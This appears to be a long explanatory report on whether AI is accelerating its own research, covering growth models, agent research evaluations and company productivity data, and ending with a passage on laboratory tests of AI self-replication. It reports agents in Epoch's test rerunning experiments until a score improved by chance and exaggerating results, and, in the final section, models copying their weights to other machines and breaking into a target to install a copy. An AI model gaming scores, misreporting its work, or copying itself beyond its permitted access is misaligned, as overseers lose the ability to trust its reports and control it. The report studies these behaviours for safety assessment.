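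In their 2025 Forethought report on automated AI research, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson made some of the most favourable estimates. They compared how fast efficiency doubles in particular areas of AI with how fast research inputs grow, and put the ratio between 1 and 4. In the worked example, with λ still at 0.6, a ratio of 4 would make each doubling take 73 per cent as long as the last, and A would reach infinity in less than four times the length of the first doubling.

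Other estimates are lower. Ege Erdil and colleagues studied chess programs in 2024, and Davidson and Thomas Houlden studied computer vision in 2025. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) looks at several fields, including language models. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) collects these results and adds an estimate based mainly on how much cheaper it has become to run a model at a fixed level of performance. The last column below shows what each central estimate would mean if λ were 0.6.

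| What the estimate covers | Central estimate of λ/β | Range | Length of each doubling compared with the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess programs (Erdil and colleagues) | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 | 109% |
| Efficiency of running AI models (Tadepalli) | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 97% |
| Computer vision (Davidson and Houlden) | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 | 93% |
| Language models (Ho and Whitfill) | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 | 82% |

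Most of the central estimates are above one, so an explosion driven by software alone is a real possibility. But three of the four ranges include values above and below one, and the data are poor. Ho and Whitfill stress that researchers have only very imperfect measures of the inputs and outputs of AI research. Estimates of inputs often start from a company's total headcount, which includes sales and payroll staff.

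The historical ratio comes from a period when researchers were also getting far more computing power every year. If some of their gains came from that extra computing power, adding AI labour to an automated laboratory with a fixed number of chips would achieve less than the ratio implies.

### When chips are scarce

AI researchers need computing power to test their ideas. How much a shortage of it would hold them back depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily a laboratory can make up for having little of one input by using more of another. If a laboratory got a hundred times as much labour but no more chips, and the two inputs carried equal weight, its total research effort would rise about thirtyfold with an elasticity of 2, perhaps because the extra researchers would design cleverer small experiments. With an elasticity of 0.5, its effort would almost double,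 and adding even more labour could not raise it beyond that.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out what this means for the growth equation. If the elasticity is above one, the condition for an explosion is still that λ exceeds β. If it is exactly one, λ must first be multiplied by labour's share of research effort. With λ = 0.6 and a labour share of one half, the product is 0.3, well below a β of 0.5. If the elasticity is below one, there is no explosion unless ideas get easier to find as research advances. Whitfill and Wu think it fairly implausible that ideas get easier to find, since a constant number of human researchers could then have produced an explosion without AI.

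Even if the elasticity is exactly one, the estimates count against a fast takeoff. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries make up about a third of the cost of training AI models. If labour's share of research effort is similar, a fast takeoff requires λ/β to exceed about 3, but every central estimate in the table is below 2.

To estimate the elasticity, Whitfill and Wu compiled 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. As computing became cheaper relative to wages, the companies used far more research computing per employee. The estimated elasticity was 2.58, so computing power and labour looked like good substitutes.

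They then changed the unit from computing power to experiments, because a new idea may have to be tested on a model nearly as large as the newest ones, which have grown enormously. They divided each company's research computing by the computing it used to train models, to get the number of large experiments it could run. With the same 27 observations, the estimated elasticity was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the elasticity were zero, extra researchers would add nothing without extra experiments.

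The answers differ because a single calculation became much cheaper relative to wages, while an experiment on the scale of the newest model became more expensive because models grew so fast. Companies spent a growing share of their money on computing throughout. That looks like replacing labor with computing if they were buying calculations, but if they were buying experiments, it looks like they needed them despite the rising price.

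Whitfill and Wu urge caution about both numbers. They had no direct figures for research computing, so they assumed that every company in every year used a third as much computing for research as for training, a ratio that a news report had given for OpenAI in 2024. In effect, they assumed that the number of large experiments stayed constant, and they warn that the experiment-based estimate could be "badly wrong" if it changed. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that about 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 went on experiments and 10 per cent on final training runs. The two figures may define training differently, but the gap between them shows that outsiders know little about the ratio.

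The disagreement is about how well findings from small models apply to large ones. If AI systems became much better than human researchers at predicting large-scale results from small experiments, a limited supply of chips would slow their research less than it slowed human researchers' work.

Training could also run short of computing power. Cunningham and colleagues discuss evidence that algorithmic progress has mostly helped very large models. If so, an automated laboratory with a fixed number of chips might discover excellent algorithms but lack the computing power to use them. But Cunningham and colleagues add that laboratories may have looked for methods that work at large scale because they expected to have more chips each year, and that with a fixed number they would look for different methods.

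### More money, more chips

The number of chips can grow over a few years, because more capable AI earns money that companies can spend on computing. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, combine this economic loop with the technological one. In their simple simulation, fitted to trends in AI progress, automating all software research and 5 per cent of the work in other sectors produces infinite growth within six years. They find that bottlenecks don't overturn this result if AI takes over tasks quickly enough.

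The economic loop makes an acceleration easier to sustain, but also slower and more visible. Companies have to build data centres and find electricity for them, and other people can refuse to allow this. Cunningham and colleagues note that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Governments have more opportunities to respond to an acceleration that depends on construction than to one that happens entirely in software.

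### More copies or better researchers

In the simple model, enough copies of a weak AI can replace any researcher. Tadepalli objects that this would imply that some number of first-year computer-science students could together do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. He therefore separates efficiency, which determines how much AI labour a chip supplies, from capability, which he defines as the share of research tasks that AI can do at all.

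AI's efficiency and capability both have to improve fast enough, because a lot of one can't make up for too little of the other. If only efficiency improves, AI finishes its own tasks almost instantly, but progress is held up by the tasks people still have to do. If only capability improves, the same amount of AI labour has to be spread over more and more tasks.

Tadepalli estimates the growth of capability from METR's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that a model completes in half of its attempts. He combines the horizon's growth with the spread of task lengths in METR's tests and calculates that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 per cent of the research work that people still do. By this estimate, capability improves about three and a half times as fast as an explosion requires. Efficiency improves only 1.07 times as fast as required, which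 is the figure in the table above.

When he varied all the inputs across the ranges in the published evidence, 49 per cent of 200,000 simulated cases produced an explosion. He warns that this is not the probability of an explosion, since the percentage depends on the ranges he chose. His model also leaves out the computing power that experiments and training need. Including the shortage of computing power that Whitfill and Wu studied could only lower the percentage.

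The capability figure is probably the less secure of the two, even though it exceeds the threshold by more. It depends on the assumptions that a model can do every research task up to a certain length and none beyond it, and that METR's 96 tasks are typical of AI research. Ord points out that a system's time horizon could become infinite while it still lacked creativity or the ability to learn from few examples, because the tests don't measure either.

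### The 15 per cent threshold

Cunningham and colleagues break the self-improvement loop into links. Each link has an elasticity, and the strength of the loop is the product of these elasticities. If a 1 per cent improvement in algorithms makes AI 2 per cent more capable, and a 1 per cent gain in capability makes research 0.3 per cent faster, the loop has a strength of 0.6. If there are several loops, their strengths add up, and progress accelerates when the total is above one. Because the elasticities within a loop are multiplied, one very weak link can make the whole loop weak.

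To apply the rule, they measure capability with Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests on one scale. They estimate that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have each roughly tripled every year, which gives a λ/β of one. Tripling algorithmic efficiency adds about seven points to the index, so the loop sustains itself only if a seven-point gain triples research effort, an increase of roughly 15 per cent per point.

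They then compare this threshold with the progress of Anthropic's models, which gained 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 and Claude Opus 4.8. Early in that period, studies had found no clear benefit from AI in software engineering. Anthropic's staff later estimated that AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point, so the loop falls short of the 15 per cent threshold. Reaching it would have required about a ninefold gain.

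Even 9 per cent is probably too high as an average. Cunningham's group thinks the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate, and if the true gain were twofold, the result would be about 4 per cent. When staff work faster, total research effort also rises by a smaller percentage than their speed does, because computing power is a large part of that effort.

But an average over 16 points may not show a recent rise. If productivity had doubled over the last four of those points, the recent gain would be about 19 per cent per point, above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the return has been increasing, and they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

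They call the calculation "very rough" and say they have almost no direct evidence on how much a gain in capability adds to research effort. The threshold is no more certain, because it depends on the estimate of algorithmic progress. Their paper lists several other estimates, and the table shows what the threshold becomes if one of them replaces the threefold figure and everything else stays the same.

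| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Productivity gain needed per index point |
|---|---|
| 1.5 times (initial training, small models) | 42% |
| 2.5 times (initial training, largest models) | 18% |
| 3 times (the figure they use) | 15% |
| 3.5 times (all stages of development) | 13% |
| 10 times (all stages of development, a 2026 estimate) | 7% |

With the last estimate, a gain of 9 per cent per point would be enough to reach the threshold. An error in the other direction is just as possible. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months, so research effort may now be growing much faster than threefold a year. At fivefold, the threshold would be about 23 per cent. The calculation shows which numbers matter, but it is weak evidence that the loop is below the threshold today.

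### Progress that stays narrow

For the loop to work, AI only has to get better at improving algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues call such abilities narrow and those that matter to the wider economy broad. A program can easily check whether a change makes training faster, so AI can practise that kind of work millions of times. It is harder to check whether a business strategy or a medical treatment plan is good. Progress in narrow abilities could therefore accelerate while broad ones keep improving at their old pace.

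Evidence of sustained growth in AI research is therefore not yet evidence of a system that could take control of anything. This is only partly reassuring, because success at finding software flaws is also easy to check, so an ability that could do serious harm might accelerate along with the narrow ones. An AI that was good only at research might also discover a way to learn efficiently from few examples, which would help it with everything else.

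Progress may also come in spurts. Suppose that training a model has two steps that use equal amounts of computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI cut the computing power for that step to zero, training would be only twice as efficient. Growth would look explosive for a while and then stop until AI learned to improve the other step. METR has seen something similar on a small scale. When it paid for AI agents to speed up the training of a small language model, the agents found cheap improvements at first but made little further progress after the first few thousand dollars of spending.

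### The time around the loop

In the equation, AI improves continuously, and each tiny gain immediately helps to produce the next. Real laboratories have to design, train and test a new system before it can help with research, and Ord calls the time this takes the "generation time". His condition for infinite growth is that the generation time shrink towards zero, but it also has to shrink fast enough.

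A reaches infinity in a finite time if each trip around the loop takes half as long as the one before, as in Yudkowsky's argument about computing speed. If the trips instead take a year, half a year, a third of a year, a quarter of a year and so on, they also become arbitrarily short, but their total length grows without limit, so A never reaches infinity. The size of the gain on each trip hardly matters. An AI that became a million times better on every trip would still never reach infinity if every trip took at least a day.

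In the earlier case with λ = 0.6, suppose each trip doubles efficiency, the first takes a year, and none can take less than three months. The trips get shorter for about 11 years and then stay at three months, so efficiency grows sixteenfold every year from then on. Ord expects something of this shape, with growth speeding up as machines replace people, levelling off at a faster steady rate, and finally slowing as the system nears some limit.

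This is a strong argument that AI won't become infinite, but it does little to rule out danger. As far as Ord knows, nobody working on these models believes that AI will literally become infinite, and he warns that even a tenfold speed-up would bring many of the same dangers.

His more troubling result is that whether growth ends in an explosion depends on how the loop behaves at every level of AI capability, and researchers can measure only the levels AI has already reached. An elasticity above one this year is evidence for an explosion, but it can't confirm one unless the equation has the right form.

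*Second-wave endogenous growth models and automation*, an essay on an effective altruism forum, suggests that people who study AI risk have relied too heavily on Jones's approach, partly because Jones happened to take an interest in AI. In a rival family of models, each product gets harder to improve, but firms move on to new products that are still easy to improve. If AI researchers can likewise keep switching to fresh approaches, an estimate of β based on any single approach will be too high for the field as a whole.

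### Measurements that would narrow the dispute

The most valuable number to know is probably how fast the newest AI models are becoming more efficient. Tadepalli calculates that knowing it exactly would remove 45 per cent of the uncertainty about whether his growth model explodes, while knowing all his other inputs would remove 24 per cent. Existing estimates of this rate differ by a factor of ten. Companies could narrow the range by publishing how much computing power they have used to train models since 2024, and by testing new algorithms on models of several sizes.

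Outsiders also need to know how companies divide their research budgets between staff, experiments and running AI systems that do research. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on the AI share, though they show that the effect of better AI on research effort should depend on it. With the estimates they cite, AI labour would have to account for at least half of research spending before the self-improvement loop could sustain itself. Those estimates date from 2023 and combine studies of different tasks, but a company whose AI share was 5 per cent would have some reason to doubt that an explosion was close.

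Experiments could show how well computing power substitutes for researchers better than more years of company accounts could. A laboratory could randomly give some teams more computing power and others more researchers, then compare their progress. Cunningham and colleagues admit that this would be expensive and suggest using AI agents in place of the extra researchers. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more they would achieve with twice the staff, twice the computing power, or both.

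Ord suggests requiring companies to report their generation times, especially for the main stages of training. If a laboratory cut the time between models from six months to six weeks, that would be a warning sign that might not show up in the capability index alone. Repeated measurements would be more useful than a single one because they would show whether the returns to better AI are still rising and whether generation times are still falling. If λ/β is close to one, as in Tadepalli's central estimate, even good data will not settle the long-run outcome, and the current speed of research will matter more for policy than whether the ratio is above or below one.

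## Tests and company records of AI doing AI research

By the autumn of 2026 there were many figures on how much AI contributes to AI research. They seemed to contradict one another because the tests and company records measured different things. Claude had made a piece of training code 52 times as fast, and it was writing most of Anthropic's new code. But when researchers gave Claude a whole research question and six days to work on it, the experts who marked the results rejected them.

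### Giving an agent a real research question

In most tests of AI research, an agent tries to improve a known metric, such as a model's score on an exam. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested how agents would do without such a metric. They gave agents the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but were not yet public, so the agents could not look up the answers. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was about detecting when a model for tabular data receives data unlike the data it was trained on.

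For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for model use, separate credits for graphics chips and full web access. The original authors then graded the agent's paper as they would a conference submission. Kirgis and colleagues call this a shadow evaluation. One paper scored 2 out of 6, a reject, and the other scored 1, a strong reject.

The agents handled the engineering well. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing set-ups and ran hundreds of experiments, and people had to fix only one software fault. Nine of the eleven colleagues who made a prediction about this had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

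Both agents failed on judgement. They started with ideas much like the original authors', then dropped them after small tests on hand-picked or artificial data. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent failed to build a detector and argued that none could exist, which its reviewer called a "proof by example" fallacy. An AI reviewer read the drafts over fifteen rounds of revision and never recommended acceptance, but the agents added caveats instead of starting again. Each finished with more than half of its $3,000 unspent.

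When the team repeated one of the tests with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software, the new agent failed in similar ways, except that it spent its whole budget in just over two days.

Two papers and five runs, two of them pilots, are not much evidence. The reviewers knew that a machine had written the work, and they had already answered the same question in their own way. Some of the core team also disclose that they are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. Their doubts are more likely to have affected the diagnosis than the marks, since the AI reviewer kept rejecting the drafts too. The core team's diagnosis is a lack of creativity, but some co-authors blame faulty reasoning instead.

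The lack of a human control is a bigger weakness. The original authors spent months on their papers, and nobody tested what a skilled outsider could do with the same question in six days. Reviewers might have rejected that person's paper too. Kirgis and colleagues partly answer this objection by noting that their main agents stopped with money left over, so more time would probably have produced a longer paper with the same faults.

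*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a similar test by Epoch AI that produced a numerical score. The agents had to invent a training technique as good as one from a recent paper they had never seen. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each got 3,000 hours of graphics-chip time and no internet access. Sol's method achieved 35 per cent of the gain from the paper's technique on a generous reading, but only 15 per cent after allowing for how much it slowed training. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement, although Kirgis and colleagues note that Anthropic deliberately limited that model's abilities in frontier AI research, which may have held it back.

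Both models reran nearly identical experiments until one scored better by chance, and both exaggerated their results. The agents in the shadow evaluations, by contrast, had dropped attractive claims that their data didn't support. The scoring may explain the difference, because luck can raise a numerical score but is less likely to persuade a critical reader.

Epoch also tried newer models that had probably seen the paper in training, and they still fell short of its result. This suggests that AI is limited by its engineering as well as its ideas, though the test covers only one technique.

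### Why some scores are so high

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports much better results. Each time the company releases a model, it gives the model code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

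Also in April, Anthropic published results from AI agents that had worked on an open problem in AI safety, whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. A score of 0 per cent means that the strong model does no better than its weak supervisor, and 100 per cent means that it does as well as if it had trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23 per cent in roughly a week. The agents reached 97 per cent after 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing power. They designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and devised the scoring, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

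An automatic score lets an agent make progress by trying many times. Suppose one attempt in 50 makes some code 5 per cent faster. An engineer with time for 50 attempts gains 5 per cent. An agent that makes 4,000 attempts finds 80 such improvements, which together make the code about 50 times as fast. This assumes that improvements keep turning up, which is more likely in code that nobody has tuned before.

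Epoch's test also had a numerical score, so the score alone can't explain the difference. An agent can quickly measure how fast a piece of code runs and get almost the same result on each run. Testing a new training technique takes many hours of chip time and gives a result that varies by chance, so the agent gets fewer attempts and learns less from each one.

An open research question may have no score, and a dull hypothesis doesn't produce an error message. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that an AI judge that could reliably recognize good research would allow rapid progress, because developers could use its judgments to train agents. They can't tell whether their own AI reviewer could do this, because none of the papers it reviewed was good.

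How much this matters depends on how AI advances. Anthropic argues that most progress is incremental. Researchers make something bigger, see what breaks, fix it and try again, and Claude is good at that kind of work. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how much of the work at leading companies depends on open-ended research. If very little of it does, agents could speed up AI development a great deal while still failing every shadow evaluation.

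Anthropic also has some evidence that Claude's judgement is improving. It found 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude chose a poor next step, and had various models propose their own. Claude Opus 4.5's proposal was rated better than the researcher's choice 51 per cent of the time, and Mythos Preview's was rated better 64 per cent of the time. But another Claude model did the rating, and because Anthropic picked moments when people had gone wrong, beating them half the time doesn't amount to human-level judgement.

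### What the companies count

In May 2026 Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase, up from a few per cent before February 2025. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because more code isn't necessarily better code. Some of the code does work that people would otherwise have left undone.

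The share of code that AI writes is a poor measure of how much work people still have to do. The Chinese business site Huxiu's survey of self-improvement research, *递归自我改进* (2026), reports that AI writes over 75 per cent of Google's production code, but that only 11.9 per cent of proposed code changes there involve little human interaction. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that the time people need to review code has become the bottleneck at Anthropic.

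Anthropic's index comes closer to measuring who does the research. It puts the share of the company's AI research and development that Claude "leads" at 26 per cent. But Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, and outsiders can't check them. Claude's share of the progress may also be smaller than 26 per cent, since it may lead mostly the easier tasks.

OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had built an "automated research intern". *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. A follow-up that OpenAI published in November under a similar title reported how often agents succeed on their own. Between March and October, their estimated success rate rose from 23 to 46 per cent on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from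 13 to 35 per cent on tasks of four to eight hours.

An agent that fails about two thirds of day-long tasks when working alone may still be useful as an intern, because an intern has a supervisor. The success rate also varied widely by type of work, with 79 per cent for monitoring training runs and 25 per cent for writing the code that runs finished models. OpenAI cautions that part of the improvement may come from researchers changing which tasks they give the agents, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026).

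Infobae also reports that OpenAI's researchers credited people with every central idea behind GPT-6 Astra, released in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some researchers said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. One said the main idea was his own but worked well only after Codex suggested a change. These accounts come from a few interviews, but they concern coming up with ideas, the part of research where agents have looked weakest.

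OpenAI's researchers are using much more AI, but measured progress has not yet risen as much. The median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI agents a day in October, 62 per cent more than in September. The Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) says that frontier models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on OpenAI's version of Epoch's Capabilities Index. Epoch's own estimate is 14 points a year since late 2024. The two versions may not match exactly, but if they do, progress is only about 17 per cent faster.

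### Why people misjudge their own speed-up

Many of the largest figures come from asking staff how much AI helps them. A 2025 trial by METR showed that such answers can be very wrong. METR recruited 16 experienced programmers to do 246 tasks on software projects they knew well, and decided at random whether they could use AI on each task. Beforehand, the programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24 per cent. Afterwards, they believed it had saved them 20 per cent, but they had taken 19 per cent longer with AI.

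The tools in that trial are long out of date, so the slowdown is a historical result. The trial is still good evidence that people can be wrong even about whether such tools speed up their work or slow it down.

METR ran a follow-up with newer tools and published early results in February 2026. Programmers from the first trial were now about 18 per cent faster with AI, and new recruits about 4 per cent faster, although both results were also consistent with no effect. Many programmers held back tasks that they didn't want to do without AI, so the trial missed some of the work where AI helps most. METR concluded that the true speed-up was probably larger and that the trial needed a different design.

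The fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported was the median answer in a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff about Mythos Preview, and the company expects the true figure was somewhat lower. By the autumn, staff using its best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* The article took that figure from a METR report based on informal polls and interviews.

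### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

That report, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), is the closest look outsiders have published. METR's staff reviewed internal data on test scores, computing power and staffing, and held about 15 interviews. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) notes that METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use its models for free.

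METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. The main evidence is Anthropic's version of the Capabilities Index, on which scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

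Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the scores are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. According to Bot Mutiny, METR gives two possible explanations for the lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or its models may be less tuned to the tests than other companies' models.

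METR is confident that faster growth in training computing power did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80 per cent of the current speed-up, mostly by assisting people rather than working alone. On that estimate, if the pace has risen from 1 to 1.9, AI accounts for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9. But nobody can observe how Anthropic would have progressed over the same year without AI, so that share is far less certain than the rise in scores.

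Readers also have to take much of the report on trust, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster.

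Weeks earlier, in September, Anthropic had found no sustained twofold acceleration. But the blogger thezvi says in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the company's report that month on Claude Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more, which is within METR's range. He adds that including recent unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

### How the figures fit together

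A research project might take 100 hours, with half spent writing code and running experiments and the other half spent choosing questions, waiting for results and deciding what they mean. If AI makes the first half 12 times as fast, the project takes about 54 hours, and the team completes about 1.85 times as many projects in the same time.

In that laboratory, AI could write nearly all the code, and staff could truthfully report doing part of their job 12 times as fast, while overall progress did not quite double. An agent could also pass every test of the first half but fail a shadow evaluation, which depends on the second half. The numbers are invented, but they show that a high figure for one activity is compatible with a modest figure for the whole.

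The second half limits this laboratory to at most double its pace, which is the kind of bottleneck Thorstad described. METR saw no significant bottleneck that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months, but its view changed several times as it received more information, and it is not confident in the assessment. A single doubling also doesn't show whether the loop has passed the threshold of 15 per cent per index point that Cunningham and colleagues calculated.

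### A claim of safety that METR did not accept

Companies also use such evidence to argue that the danger is low. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. In a review published in May, METR (2026) judged that the report did not adequately support this conclusion.

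Part of Anthropic's case rested on a survey of its staff. METR criticized the survey's sample size, the framing of its questions and its calibration (how well the answers matched reality). METR also objected that the report overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it. A laboratory that still employs people could therefore already be moving too fast for its safety checks.

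METR kept its verdict in an updated version, *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*. The verdict does not mean that Opus 4.6 was dangerous, since a poorly supported conclusion can still be true. But a company that calls a risk "very low" should meet the same standard of evidence as someone who predicts disaster.

Anthropic's next risk report, in August, got a better review. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the models the company had on 15 July were low. The review also found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

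### What would count as a closed loop

A loop is closed when an AI system improves itself without human help and the improved system then makes the next improvement. Wen (2026) points out in the survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* that repeated optimization is not enough, and that the system must also get better at producing improvements. Wen finds that some systems have done this in limited settings, but that nobody has shown self-improvement that reliably accelerates.

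Huxiu's *AI是如何一步步学着改进自己的？* (2026) reports that AIDE², a system that revises the tools and instructions of an automated experimenter, ran unattended for eight days and produced seven successive improvements, which also helped on tasks it had not seen. But nobody has shown that the final version was better than the first at designing another improvement. In a different experiment, according to Huxiu's later survey, a model that edited its own weights kept improving for eight rounds, but smaller models gained nothing or made themselves worse.

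A direct test would compare generations of the same system. Researchers would give the first, second and third versions the same starting model, the same computing budget and no human help, then measure how much each version improved that model. Rising gains, such as 10, 12 and 15 per cent, would be evidence of a loop that strengthens itself, while shrinking gains, such as 10, 6 and 3 per cent, would show that the loop works but weakens. People outside the company would have to set the final tests and keep them secret, because Epoch's agents showed how readily a system can inflate a score it can see.

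A company could run a randomized trial in which some research teams use the newest model and others use last year's, with equal computing power. If the newer model's advantage grew with each generation, the feedback would be getting stronger. The company could also withdraw human direction from one area of research for a few months and see whether progress continued. Shadow evaluations could check the agents' judgement, provided that people took the same test. If expert reviewers accepted the agents' papers as often as those of skilled researchers with the same time and budget, it would be much harder to argue that AI can do only the engineering.

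## Laboratory tests of AI self-replication

Copying is easier to test than research ability because testers can check at the end of a trial whether a second copy of the model answers questions. Still, the published results look contradictory. In December 2024, a Chinese team announced that AI systems had crossed a "red line" by replicating themselves. Four months later, the UK's AI Security Institute judged that models stronger than those the team had tested posed no credible threat of self-replication.

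The two teams had set different tasks. To spread by itself, an AI system has to find a suitable computer, gain control of it, copy its weights there, start the copy, and leave the copy able to repeat the process. In every experiment below, the researchers did some of this work for the system or left it out, so a success rate means little without knowing which parts the system did alone.

### Copying with access already granted

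The red-line claim comes from Pan, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*. The team, at Fudan University in Shanghai, connected two open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 with 72 billion, to an agent program that could type commands. They told each model to replicate itself and did not intervene. A trial succeeded if a separate working copy of the model was running at the end. Qwen succeeded in 9 of 10 trials and Llama in 5 of 10.

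In those trials the copy ran on the same computer as the original. Each system started in a folder containing its own weights and software, had permission to run commands, and had enough hardware to run two full-sized models at once. The team says it had earlier seen a system copy itself between two computers on a local network, using compressed versions of the models, and that it then moved the tests to a single isolated machine for safety.

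The systems still had to work out what they were made of and how to start a second copy, which sometimes took more than 30 steps. In three trials, Llama never worked out how to copy itself. Some of its failed copies had a dummy program in place of a working model. In another failed trial, a system accidentally shut down its own model while trying to fix a fault.

This is still a modest feat, since a short script can copy files from one folder to another and start a program. BGR's *AI can now replicate itself* pointed out that the models were following instructions and that the paper had not been peer-reviewed. The experiment is good evidence that freely available models could install themselves without guidance by late 2024, but not that they could get onto a computer without its owner's permission.

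*Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025) describes a harder test by the same team. Each system had to log in to a separate target machine, simulated on the same physical server, transfer its files, install any missing software and get the copy running. The team gave 32 systems ten trials each, and 11 succeeded at least once. The smallest to succeed had 14 billion parameters, few enough to run on a personal computer. The success rate rose from 10 per cent for a model of that size to 70 per cent for one with 123 billion.

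Ten trials per system are too few to estimate success rates precisely. One success in ten is compatible with a true rate from under 1 per cent to about 45 per cent. A system with a true rate of 10 per cent would fail all ten trials about a third of the time, so some of the 21 systems that never succeeded may have had the ability too.

The Fudan tests were stricter in one respect than some later tests. Pan and colleagues used open-weight models, so that no copy would depend on a company's servers, and required each copy to have everything the original had. But they defined self-replication as copying only to a target device "which it has access to", so the system never had to break into one.

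### Testing the parts separately

RepliBench, the institute's test suite, covered more of the process but did not test it from start to finish. Black and colleagues divided its 86 tasks into 20 families across four areas. Some tasks involved work that the Fudan systems didn't have to do, such as obtaining computing power from a commercial provider. The best models did that consistently well, but they struggled to install copies on new computers and to keep access to those computers.

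Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the strongest reported result, scoring above 50 per cent on 15 of the 20 task families. A task counted as passed if the model succeeded at least once in ten attempts, so a model that succeeds in only 7 per cent of its attempts would pass slightly more than half the time. This is a sensible way to find out whether an ability exists at all, but an end-to-end run would almost never succeed if each stage worked only 7 per cent of the time.

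Black and colleagues argue that a model that can't do all the tasks probably can't replicate by itself. They do not claim that a model that passes every task can replicate. The suite is therefore most useful for showing that a weak model is safe, and it becomes less useful for this as models improve.

*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) cites the institute's later report that success in its self-replication evaluations rose from 5 per cent in 2023 to 60 per cent in 2025. This is strong evidence that the component skills are spreading, but it does not mean that a model told to replicate would succeed 60 per cent of the time.

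### Breaking in first

In May 2026, Air and Volkov's team at Palisade Research, an organization that studies dangerous AI capabilities, published the first experiments, as far as it knew, in which a model broke into another machine and put a full copy of itself there. Each target machine ran a website with one deliberate, simple weakness and no other defences. Anyone who exploited the weakness could reach login details for the whole machine.

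The researchers gave the agent the target's address and told it to break in and install a copy. The agent had to find the weakness, exploit it, and decide how to move the files and get the copy running.

News coverage of the study focused on the 81 per cent success rate for Claude Opus 4.6. Air and colleagues calculated that rate by excluding runs in which the model refused the task. The table shows the rates recalculated with refusals included.

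| Model doing the work | Working copies | Share of runs without refusals | Share of all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 29 | 81% of 36 | 73% of 40 |
| GPT-5.4 | 12 | 33% of 36 | 15% of 82 |
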